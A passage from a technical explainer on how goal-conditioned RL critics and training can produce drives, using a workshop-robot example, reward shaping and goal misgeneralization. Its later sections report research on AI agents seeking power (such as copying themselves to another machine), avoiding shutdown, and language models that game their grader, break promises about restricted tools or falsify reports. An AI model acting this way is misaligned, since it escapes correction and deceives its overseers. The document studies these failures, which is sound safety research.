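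Rescaling returns can also produce a shared term. Engineers often subtract each goal's average return and divide by its standard deviation, so that goals with large rewards don't dominate training. Subtracting the average has no effect on a(s), but dividing gives more weight to goals whose returns barely depend on the state. Suppose a wrench raises the return from 0.49 to 0.50 on three jobs and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.20 on painting. In the original units, holding the wrench lowers the average return by about 0.09. After rescaling, holding it adds 2 units on each of the three jobs and subtracts 2 on painting, which raises the average by 1. An inspector can detect this artifact by converting the critic's outputs back to the original units, which in this example reverses the sign of the wrench's average effect.

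A network may also make little use of its goal input, perhaps because the goal description is hard to interpret. If it ignores the goal completely, it minimizes squared error by predicting each state's average return over the goals that occurred there. In the original workshop table, with the four jobs equally common in both states, the critic would output 0.65 with the wrench and 0.45 without it, whatever the card. The interaction would be zero, and a(s) would be exactly right.

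This critic overestimates the value of holding the wrench by 0.45 on painting days and underestimates it by 0.25 for the frame, 0.15 for the tap and 0.05 for the pump. The errors add up to zero, whereas a bonus for the wrench under every card would raise all four values, so only the painting error resembles the effect of a drive. A simpler test is to swap the cards, which won't change this critic's outputs. An actor that relied on this critic would still fetch the wrench on painting days, so the behavior isn't harmless just because it comes from an unread card. Penalties that keep a network's outputs similar across goals could have a weaker version of this effect. *Reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards to guide learning, can put a shared term into the training target itself.

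### Checks before interpreting a shared term

Retraining the critic with another loss can reveal an offset that the original loss left undetermined. If a preference for turning right appears under InfoNCE without a penalty and vanishes under the binary or symmetrized loss, the unpenalized InfoNCE loss probably caused it. Both critics should learn from the same stored data, because a new loss can also change where an agent goes. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) compared five losses for agents that explore without outside rewards. Ordinary and symmetrized InfoNCE gave similar exploration, but the binary loss did poorly in Craftax, a survival game. Similar behavior under two losses doesn't establish that their critics have the same goal-independent component.

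An inspector also needs to compare the critic's outputs with measured returns. The inspector can start the agent many times from each state, record its returns under each goal, and split the measured table in the same way as the critic's. For a contrastive critic, the inspector should convert scores to probabilities by multiplying exp f(s,a,g) by p(g), then compare them with the agent's average behavior across goals. If the inspector instead compared them with the agent's behavior when its goal is g, the gap would include the difference between the two policies as well as the critic's errors.

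A contrastive critic's success on its training task is weak evidence that it ranks actions correctly. In *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, Singh (2026) tested contrastive critics on eight OGBench tasks, where they distinguished real futures from random ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 to 1.00 (guessing scores 0.5). But in a simple two-dimensional problem with known values, choosing the action with the highest contrastive score lost 0.98 of value on average compared with the best action. Choosing at random lost 0.57, and a critic trained directly on values lost 0.08. An ideal contrastive critic would have ranked the actions correctly, so removing the free offset is not enough to make a trained critic reliable.

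However, measured returns can be an insensitive test. In a point-robot maze, Singh found that the value-trained critic's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with reference values, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary contrastive critic. But when the robot took one action chosen by each critic and then followed the same policy, the gains over a random choice were only 0.012 and 0.007 respectively, too close to separate the two critics. An inspector would need many attempts, or a longer series of actions chosen by the critic, to detect a small difference in return.

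The measurement should also be repeated on networks trained from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. In Singh's two-dimensional problem, one type of contrastive critic lost 0.64 on average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so a single network could have been very misleading. A shared term that changes sign from seed to seed is probably an accident of training, but one that stays the same could still come from the loss or the design, which all seeds share. Only the comparison with returns can show whether the agent gains anything from the states its critic scores highly.

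## Telling a drive from an accurate forecast

The *excess* of a critic is the gap between its estimate and the reward that actually follows under the stated goal. For an action, it is

excess(s,a,g) = Q̂(s,a,g) − Q(s,a,g)

Here Q̂ is the critic's output, and Q is the average return the agent actually gets if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy for goal g. In the first painting example, where the wrench neither helped nor hindered and γ was 0.99, the workshop robot's return was 0.86 if it went straight to the board and 0.84 if it fetched the wrench first. If the critic outputs 0.89 for fetching the wrench first, the excess is 0.05.

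### Three readings of a shared term

Suppose a critic gives fetching the wrench a high value on average over the four jobs. This could be a correct forecast, since the wrench helps with three of them. It could be an estimation error, perhaps because the robot has seldom painted and the critic carries over what it learned from the other jobs. Or it could go along with a preference that sends the robot to the wrench even when its own forecasts favor going straight to work. On a frame day, the robot fetches the wrench in all three cases. On a painting day, a robot with correct forecasts and no such preference goes straight to work. A robot that overestimates the wrench's value for painting fetches it because of that forecast, while a robot with the preference fetches it even when its forecasts favor starting to paint.

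| Reading | Critic's estimate, go straight | Critic's estimate, fetch wrench | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 0.86 | 0.84 | Goes straight |
| Estimation error | 0.86 | 0.89 | Depends on how it uses the critic |
| Preference in the policy | 0.86 | 0.84 | Fetches the wrench |

The critic's estimates are the same in the first and last rows, so only the robot's behavior can distinguish a correct forecast from a preference of this kind.

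The test is more informative when the robot has to make a detour to get the useless tool. If the wrench hung right beside the paint, a robot with no drive might pick it up anyway. Varying the length of the detour also helps to measure how strong a drive is. A robot that acts as though the wrench were worth an extra 0.05 will go up to five steps out of its way for it on a painting day, but not six. If an experimenter tried only a ten-step detour, this robot would seem to have no drive.

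Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried both kinds of test on GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. The model read a text map of a maze and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed over a useless key. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time.

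If this is a drive, it is weak, because 97.2% of the model's moves were still optimal with the door gone. Choosing between two equal paths doesn't make the model's play any worse, so the 67.3% is weaker evidence than the 17%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which could mean either a preference for keys or a mistaken expectation that this one would be useful.

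Mistaken beliefs may explain many of the model's errors in mazes without keys. The researchers reconstructed the maze from the model's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. The reconstructions were blurry, so some of these moves may have been right in them only by chance.

### Which errors change a choice

Suppose a critic's errors are the same for every goal. We can divide them into a part that depends only on the state and a part that differs between actions:

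Q̂(s,a,g) = Q(s,a,g) + k(s) + u(s,a)

If k is 0.5 where the robot starts, its estimates on a painting day are 1.36 for going straight and 1.34 for fetching the wrench. The robot still goes straight, because the offset raises both estimates equally. An error a tenth as large can change the robot's choice if it raises only one estimate. If instead u is 0.05 for fetching the wrench and 0 for going straight, the estimates are 0.89 for fetching the wrench and 0.86 for going straight, so the robot fetches the wrench.

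Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, calls a policy *advantage-based* if it depends only on the differences between Q-values within a state. Adding the same offset to every Q-value in a state therefore doesn't affect such a policy. Most policies in common use are advantage-based, including those that always take the action with the highest value, those that do so except for an occasional random move, and those that choose better actions with higher probability.

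An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose the worse of two actions if that action's excess exceeds the other's by more than the true difference in value. Here the excess differs by 0.05 and the true value by only 0.02. To predict behavior, an inspector should therefore compare the excess of different actions in the same state. If the inspector looks only at the state's average effect, a large but harmless k(s) can hide a small u(s,a) that changes the agent's choice.

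The state offset matters again if the agent compares possible next states. Some agents have no Q-function but can predict where each action leads. They choose the action with the highest r + γV̂(s′), where V̂ is the critic's estimate of a state's value, so any offset in the next state's estimate affects the comparison. If the critic overestimates every state in which the robot holds the wrench by 0.5, picking up the wrench scores 0.495 too high. Looking further ahead reduces this error only slowly, because the agent still has to estimate the value of the last state it considers. With 15 steps of lookahead, the score is still 0.43 too high. The error disappears if the agent can look ahead to the end of the job.

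### Bonuses that cancel out

Reward shaping, in which trainers add extra rewards, can change which policy is best. Murphy gives the example of a soccer program that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) work through a similar problem with a bicycle. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the trainer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. Riding back and forth forever then earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle with a similar bonus circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 meters.

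Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that never causes this problem. The trainer assigns each state a number, Φ(s), called its *potential*, and rewards the agent for changes in potential:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discounted sum of these bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, after multiplication by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as do the two terms for every later state. When γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The bonus therefore lowers the return from a state by that state's potential, whatever the agent does next. For any policy, the new Q-values are

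Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Bellman's equation gives the same result for the best policy. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the optimal Q-values gives

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of { Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′) } ]

This is Bellman's equation for the task with the bonus, and its solution is Q − Φ.

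In the bicycle example, the potential would rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward would earn a bonus of 3 and a step back would lose 3, so the bonuses would cancel and riding back and forth would still lose 2 overall. For the robot, suppose that holding the wrench has a potential of 1, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. Picking up the wrench earns 0.99, but each further step with the wrench loses 0.01. If the robot never puts it down, the discounted losses add up to exactly 0.99 and cancel the bonus. If the job ends, the final state must have a potential of 0 even if the robot still has the wrench. Otherwise the robot could keep part of the bonus by finishing the job with the wrench.

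A trainer can use this result to change the goal-independent component without changing the best policy for any goal. In the workshop table at the start, holding the wrench had an average effect of +0.10. If the trainer assigns a potential of 0.5 to holding the wrench, that row drops by 0.5 under every card and its average effect becomes −0.15. An inspector who didn't know about the bonus might conclude that the robot avoids wrenches.

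Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. One example is a bonus for every step the robot holds the wrench, because no later penalty cancels it.

According to Murphy, later work extended the method to potentials that also depend on the action. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s,a), which differs between actions, so an agent that took the action with the highest new Q-value could choose wrongly. It would have to add Φ(s,a) back to each Q-value before choosing.

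Wiewiora showed that an offset in the initial Q-values has the same effect as a potential-based bonus. One learner receives the bonus, and another starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts, and they choose each action with the same probability. The proof applies to agents that store a separate value for each state and action, so it may hold only roughly for neural networks.

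Such an offset can still affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora notes that when the starting values are too low, the time it takes to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. High starting values avoid this in environments without randomness. An offset that wouldn't affect the best policy may therefore change how a partly trained agent behaves.

### How a critic's error can reach the actor

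In most actor-critic agents, the critic affects the actor only during training. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe a common way to do this. It starts from the difference between what the critic expected and what happened one step later:

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

If the critic's estimates contain a state offset k, then δ contains an extra term γk(s′) − k(s), which is a potential-based bonus with k as the potential. The −k(s) term is harmless because it is the same for every action in s. The γk(s′) term gives extra credit to actions that lead to overestimated states.

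This extra credit would cancel if training gave each action full credit for all the δ terms that follow it. Schulman and colleagues instead make the training signal less noisy by giving later terms less weight, multiplying the term l steps later by (γλ)^l, where λ is between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, everything cancels except the harmless −k(s), but when λ is 0, all of γk(s′) remains.

Suppose γ is 0.99, λ is 0.95, and the critic overestimates every state in which the robot holds the wrench by 0.5. If the robot then keeps the wrench for 15 steps until the job ends, the undeserved credit for picking it up is 0.25. On a painting day, this outweighs the 0.02 lost by making the trip, so the actor would learn to fetch the wrench. More data wouldn't help unless it also corrected the critic. Schulman and colleagues explain more generally that more samples can overcome noise, but a bias like this one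 can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

### A drive in the critic or in the actor

If an agent acts directly on its Q-values, the second and third readings describe the same thing, because an error that favors an action also motivates the agent to take it. A robot that estimates a value of 0.89 for fetching the wrench and 0.86 for going straight will fetch the wrench, and it will stop doing so if training corrects the estimate.

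In an actor-critic agent, the actor can have a drive even when the critic has no excess. Suppose the actor always fetches the wrench on painting days. The critic forecasts the reward for what the actor does, including the wasted steps, so an accurate critic gives the starting state a value of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a robot without the drive. Because the drive lowers the critic's estimate, an inspector who checked only the critic for inflated values would miss it.

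The inspector could still find the drive by comparing the two networks. A critic that estimates Q-values would give 0.86 for going straight and 0.84 for fetching the wrench, yet the actor would choose the wrench. This check may fail if the robot almost never goes straight, because the critic then has little data on the result. Training with an accurate critic should also gradually weaken the drive. It is more likely to last if painting is rare in training or if a loss of 0.02 is too small to distinguish from noise.

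An actor and a critic can disagree about what to pursue, as they did in the coin-collecting agent. Langosco and colleagues let this agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. An agent that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped just in front of the wall or come back, but the actor took the agent through and kept it moving right in all 114 attempts that reached the wall. Both networks had learned the wrong thing, so this case doesn't show an accurate critic alongside a misguided actor. Langosco and colleagues point out that a disagreement between the two could cause failures even if the critic had learned the true values.

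In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) use the example of a robot inspecting parts on an assembly line to explain why the actor and critic networks can differ so much. The actor can choose well using only information about whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs the number of parts left to forecast the reward. The most compact description sufficient for the critic doesn't even show whether the robot should accept the current part.

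A similar division appears in agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 video games. Some agents had separate actor and critic networks, while in others the two shared most of one network. Compared with the shared network, the separate actor held 23% more information about which action links two successive moments in the game, and the separate critic held 48% less. The separate critic held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate actor held 20% less. None of these agents had a goal input, but the results suggest that an inspector should examine both networks.

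The critic also influenced what the actor learned. Giving the critic an additional training task often changed the data the agent collected, and the actor's network changed as well. Correcting a critic at the end of training may therefore not remove a habit that its earlier errors helped create.

### When the reward confuses means with ends

A drive can also start with the reward function, before either network makes a mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a reward function that gives some credit to states that are only useful for what they lead to. Apart from its scale and a constant, their mistaken reward is

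r̂(s) = (1 − β) r(s) + β V(s)

The true reward is r, and V is the value of a state under the best policy, measured relative to the best long-run average reward. The *degree of conflation*, β, is 0 if the trainers reward only ends and 1 if they treat value as if it were reward.

Their example has three states. In the *common state*, the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to the *instrumental goal*, where each step gives a reward of −1. From there, the agent can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The next table uses ε = 0.01, M = 100 and β = 0.05, and sets the value of the common state to 0.

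| State | True reward | Value | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

An agent that keeps moving takes 102 steps on average for each round trip, 100 of them in the common state. Its average true reward is 99/102, or 0.97 per step, and its average mistaken reward is 1.02. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets a mistaken reward of 3.9 at every step, so training would favor staying, even though its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

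With these numbers, a degree of conflation just above 2% is enough. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M when ε is small and M is large. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the mistaken reward gets the worst true reward once M is large enough and ε small enough.

The result requires that the agent can't often visit the states with high rewards and can easily remain in a state that has a high value but a reward well below average. If the agent could always leave the common state in one step (ε = 1), no degree of conflation would make it stay at the instrumental goal.

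Trainers could create this confusion unintentionally. In a common method, people choose between short clips of behavior, and a program learns a reward function from their choices. The program treats each choice as a comparison of the rewards within the clips, but people may also consider what each clip is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues analyze the case in which people compare single moves from the same state and judge them by the value of the next state. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1.

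In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to cross a ladder to get the key it needs to complete the level. In a 2018 experiment, an agent trained with a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. According to Marklund and colleagues, completing the level would have ended the game and prevented any further reward. They also describe a hypothetical system whose only goal is to shut down. If it earned a little reward for each step towards shutting down, it might keep running to collect more.

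The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that the errors in real learned rewards won't fit their formula exactly. For an agent with many goals, it also matters whether the mistaken reward depends on the goal. The wrench doesn't help with painting, so on a painting day, adding a small part of each state's value for painting to the reward would not reward the robot for holding the wrench. But a single reward model that gave the wrench the same credit under every card would reward the robot for holding it even on a painting day.

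The same value function is harmless if the trainers use it as a potential. In the three-state example, the agent would then average 0.97 per step by moving on and −1 by staying, as it does under the true reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies a reward of this kind, the *optimal advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the value of the best action in the same state. The best action earns 0 and every worse action earns less, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles. But a program that learns the optimal advantage from people's choices will make errors, and if those errors give some loop a positive total, the agent may circle it forever.

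An inspector measuring excess must therefore score the agent by the reward for the stated goal, not the reward used in training. If the training reward is mistaken, the agent's critic could still correctly forecast 3.9 under that reward for every step at the instrumental goal. Measured by that reward, the excess would be zero, even though each of those steps loses 1 under the reward for the stated goal.

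## How training on many goals could leave a shared term

An agent can overvalue a resource even when its trainers reward the right thing and its loss leaves no free offset. A goal-conditioned network uses some of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every goal and others mainly for one or a few. Every attempt at a goal adjusts the shared parameters, but parameters that matter only for painting change only when the goal is painting. The network therefore quickly learns what holds for most goals but has far fewer examples from which to learn the exceptions.

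### A shared weight and ten corrections

A small regression model shows how large the resulting error can be. In 2004, Evgeniou and Pontil proposed a method for learning several related tasks together. The prediction for each task is a shared weight plus a correction for that task, and training penalizes large corrections. If we treat goals as tasks, the estimated worth of a resource under goal g is

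estimate(g) = w + v(g)

where w is the shared weight and v(g) is the correction. Training picks the values that minimize

Σ over g of { [true worth(g) − w − v(g)]² + λ v(g)² }

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1 and there is one example of each of ten goals, with the resource worth 1 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth. For any w, the best correction is half the gap between the true worth and w, because closing more of the gap would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error. The best w is then the average worth, 0.9.

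| | True worth | Correction | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine goals | 1 | +0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| The tenth goal | 0 | −0.45 | 0.45 | +0.45 |
| A goal not in training | Unknown | 0 | 0.90 | Unknown |

If getting the resource means giving up 0.3 of reward, an agent that acts on these estimates will get it under the tenth goal, where it is useless. Under an unfamiliar goal, the agent will give up as much as 0.9 to get it.

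The ten errors add up to zero. With no penalty on w, training adjusts it until the errors cancel out over the training examples. The goal-independent component of the estimates is exactly right, and all the error is in the interaction. Comparing only the average estimate with the average return would not reveal these errors, so an inspector has to calculate the excess separately for each goal.

More examples improve the estimate for the tenth goal only if they include that goal. With nine examples of every goal, the estimate falls to 0.09. With 99 examples of each of the other goals and still only one of the tenth, w rises to 0.95 and the estimate for the tenth is 0.47, slightly worse than the original estimate.

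The penalty isn't essential. Suppose a learner without one starts with w and all the corrections at 0. At each update it draws one of the ten goals at random, then changes both w and that goal's correction by a tenth of the error. On average, its estimate for the tenth goal rises from 0 to 0.65 after 23 updates, then falls to 0.33 after 100 and 0.12 after 200. By the 100th update, the average error over the ten goals is practically zero, because it shrinks by 11% per update while the differences between the goals' errors shrink by only 1%. If trainers stop early, a network can therefore have an accurate average across goals but a large error for an unusual one.

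With enough updates, this learner gets all ten training goals right, but it still assigns a high value to the resource under goals it wasn't trained on. Every update adds the same amount to w, the resource's default value, as to one of the corrections, so w always equals the sum of the corrections. For the learner to make no errors on the training goals, w must therefore be 9/11, or about 0.82.

A real network computes its estimates from the goal's description instead of storing a separate correction for each goal. It might therefore treat a new card for varnishing like one for painting and leave the wrench on the wall, or it might miss the similarity. The regression shows how the error could arise, but we can't use its numbers to predict how large the error will be in a deep network.

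### Goals that punish the resource

Training can have the opposite effect if the resource is harmful under some goals. The next table keeps the penalty at 1, with one example of each goal. The last column gives the average squared error of a network that ignores the goal and always predicts the average. This error roughly measures how much a network gains by reading its card.

| Worth of the resource in training | Shared weight | Estimate where it is worth least | Error from ignoring the goal |
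|---|---|---|---|
| 1 under nine goals, 0 under one | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 1 under nine goals, −1 under one | 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1 under five goals, −1 under five | 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

A single goal that penalizes the resource is enough to make the estimate negative under that goal, so the agent leaves the resource alone. But the shared weight hardly changes, and the agent would still give up as much as 0.8 to get the resource under an unfamiliar goal. An even split removes the shared weight, but this doesn't guarantee good behavior either, because an estimate of 0 is still too high if the resource is harmful under a new goal.

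Experiments on agents with one goal suggest that a few exceptions in training can greatly change what an agent learns, depending on what the exceptions are. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their agent became much better at pursuing it in new places, and more random placement helped further. They also trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Agents still did this when the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, and the behavior persisted until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner probably still worked fairly well while the cheese was always nearby, whereas heading right could fail completely when the coin was placed anywhere in the level.

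Adding painting days may not be enough to teach the workshop robot to read the card if the wrench hangs beside the paint and takes almost no effort to fetch. The robot would gain more from reading the card if fetching the wrench on painting days meant a long detour.

### Reinforcing the search for power

One argument that training could make AI systems seek power for its own sake relies on a similar mechanism. People will train these systems to complete tasks reliably and with little supervision. Many tasks involve getting resources such as money, computing time or access to other systems, so a successful system will often acquire them. On each task, training reinforces whatever inside the network produced the successful actions. A circuit that has led to acquiring resources on thousands of tasks might then operate on a task that doesn't require them. In a mild case, an agent would habitually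 reserve a little more computing time than its experiments needed. In a dangerous one, it might copy itself to another machine on the grounds that a backup would help it serve its user.

The argument is incomplete. A system that acquires money only when the task needs it earns the same reward on those tasks as one that always acquires it, so reinforcement alone doesn't favor always acquiring money. Something about the network has to favor that habit, such as the greater number of updates that shared parameters receive.

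*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that training can at least spread a trait that is not part of its reward function. In a simple simulation, the reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality, and some actions also had a trait that did not affect reward. Although the reward function was the same in every run, the trait became more common during training when it occurred mostly in good actions and rarer when it occurred mostly in bad ones. The paper tracks such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between the trait and success.

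Suppose the robot fetches the wrench half the time under every card, and fetching it raises the return by 0.4 on three jobs but lowers it by 0.02 on painting. For a habit that is present half the time, the covariance with return is a quarter of the difference it makes, which is 0.1 for each of the three jobs and −0.005 for painting. If one parameter controls how often the robot fetches the wrench under all four cards, the total upward pressure is 60 times the downward pressure, and the robot fetches the wrench more often even on painting days. A parameter that acts only on painting days would receive just the −0.005, and the robot would slowly stop fetching the wrench on those days. The outcome depends on how much of the habit the network controls through shared parameters.

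Skeptics of the argument see only the usual reasons for pursuing useful means. An agent that can't foresee all its tasks has good reason to keep some savings, just as people buy insurance they usually don't need. At some level, every agent also has to act without working out why. A muscle contracts when a nerve fires, whatever the movement is for, but the movement can still serve a purpose. On this view, a circuit that simply acquires things could be how an agent carries out a sensible policy.

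Defenders reply that the argument is about whether the agent as a whole acquires things when its own plans give it no reason to, not about its parts. Some of this disagreement is about words, but part of it can be tested. Suppose reserving spare computing time costs $1 and saves $20 if a job overruns, so that reserving it is worthwhile when the chance of an overrun is above 5%. An agent with a sensible policy should stop reserving the time once it learns that the chance on this job is only 1%. If it understands this and still reserves the time, it has a drive to acquire resources.

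An intermediate view is that training would leave a bias towards acquiring too much, because acquiring things so often works. The regression supports this view. Its estimate for the tenth goal is 0.45, well above the true value of 0 but well below its estimate of 0.95 for the other goals. The agent therefore gives up more than it should to get the resource, but there is a limit to what it will give up.

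If AI agents have a drive towards power, the argument goes, they will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and they will seek it in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan. Neither prediction distinguishes them well from flexible agents with many useful habits, which would also be easy to steer towards power and would sometimes follow those habits where they didn't help. Rewarding outcomes more accurately wouldn't distinguish them either, because both kinds of agent take the same actions whenever a task requires power.

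### What the training record leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar ask which goals an agent could have learned, given how it behaved in training. They assume the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent took the best available action in every state it visited during training. In the coin game, this set includes a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level.

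Suppose the workshop robot trained only on the frame, the tap and the pump, and always fetched the wrench. Its behavior is equally compatible with a reward for finishing the job on the card and with that same reward plus a bonus for picking up the wrench. If training also includes painting days on which the robot goes straight to the board, any bonus larger than the 0.02 it would lose by taking the detour is ruled out. Smaller bonuses remain possible, because they wouldn't have changed anything the robot did.

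The theorem in their paper concerns an agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. Given any compatible goal under which shutting down is best, we can swap the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for another new state that the agent can reach and revisit. The altered goal is still compatible because the agent visited neither state in training. But the agent can now collect the high reward repeatedly, while it would receive the reward for shutting down only once, so it does better to keep running.

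If there are n places where this exchange works, every compatible goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is half when n is 1 and 90% when n is 9. A place counts only if the agent's expected discounted number of visits is greater than 1. For a place d steps away where the agent can remain forever, this means

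γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ) > 1

The condition holds for places up to 22 steps away when γ is 0.9, and up to 459 steps away when γ is 0.99. More far-sighted agents therefore have more reasons to avoid shutdown.

The proof also assumes that no reward is negative and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. If rewards could be negative, shutdown might be the best way to avoid a penalty. The most questionable assumption is that the trained agent's goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the reward in training was always a yellow diagonal line, so pursuing lines and pursuing yellow things were equally compatible with training. When the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line was in the way. Langosco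 and colleagues report that their agents' mistaken goals were consistent across random seeds. Training evidently favors some compatible goals over others, so the proportion of compatible goals that avoid shutdown is not the probability that a trained agent will avoid it.

A network may not have to learn a reward function. The coin agent's actor headed somewhere other than where its critic assigned the highest value, so no single reward function described both. Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that the agent has a drive to stay on. The agent avoids shutdown because running yields more reward under the goal it has learned. An inspector who knew only the trainers' intended goal could mistake this for a drive, particularly if shutting down would have served that goal just as well.

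### Keys and chests

The agent that hoarded surplus keys had learned to collect every key because that worked well in its training mazes, where chests outnumbered keys. Nothing in those mazes taught it that a key could be worthless, just as nothing corrects the regression's estimate for a goal outside its training set.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because collecting keys is closely related to opening chests but happens more often, which makes it easier to learn. The game shows the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach these pictures while chests were still unopened. A preference for anything that looks like a key would explain this better than a miscalculation of how many keys it needed, although the agent may have failed to distinguish the display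 from the maze.

A more recent version of the game shows more clearly which mazes can expose the habit. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a 13-by-13 grid with up to 10 keys and 10 chests. It compares the true goal, which rewards only opening chests, with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent pursuing the proxy collects keys a little too early but still opens chests. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys it can't use. Training on mazes with few keys therefore puts little pressure on an agent to abandon the proxy, even though the reward function is correct and the two goals aren't quite identical in those mazes.

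These agents had no goal input, so a closer test would train an agent on many goals that need keys and then give it a goal that doesn't.

### Learning to please the grader

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence that an aim can become stronger across many tasks. The aim here is approval from the *grader*, the program or model that scores answers in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* if it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

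Simply telling a model what its grader wants is an unreliable test because the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on invented articles and textbooks written as if certain facts were true. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, while its users preferred ordinary for-loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is

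rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the other party prefers them

If the first copy wrote comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favor. Reversing both preferences matters because a model that had only read a lot about comprehensions might write more of them in either case. The reversal also prevents the model from satisfying everyone at once.

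The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The models had therefore become more responsive to the grader, rather than to authority in general.

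The change also affected honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more in the late version than in the early one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its grader gap from 33 to 86 points. They also trained three versions of the model, each to please a particular party, and each version favored its own party on short programming tasks. Because the original model already had a gap of 33 points, a positive score doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning caused it. Growth in the gap from one stage of a run to the next is more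 informative.

The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It is unclear which difference between Olmo 3 and the model that showed the effect, or between their training, explains this, but this kind of reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking.

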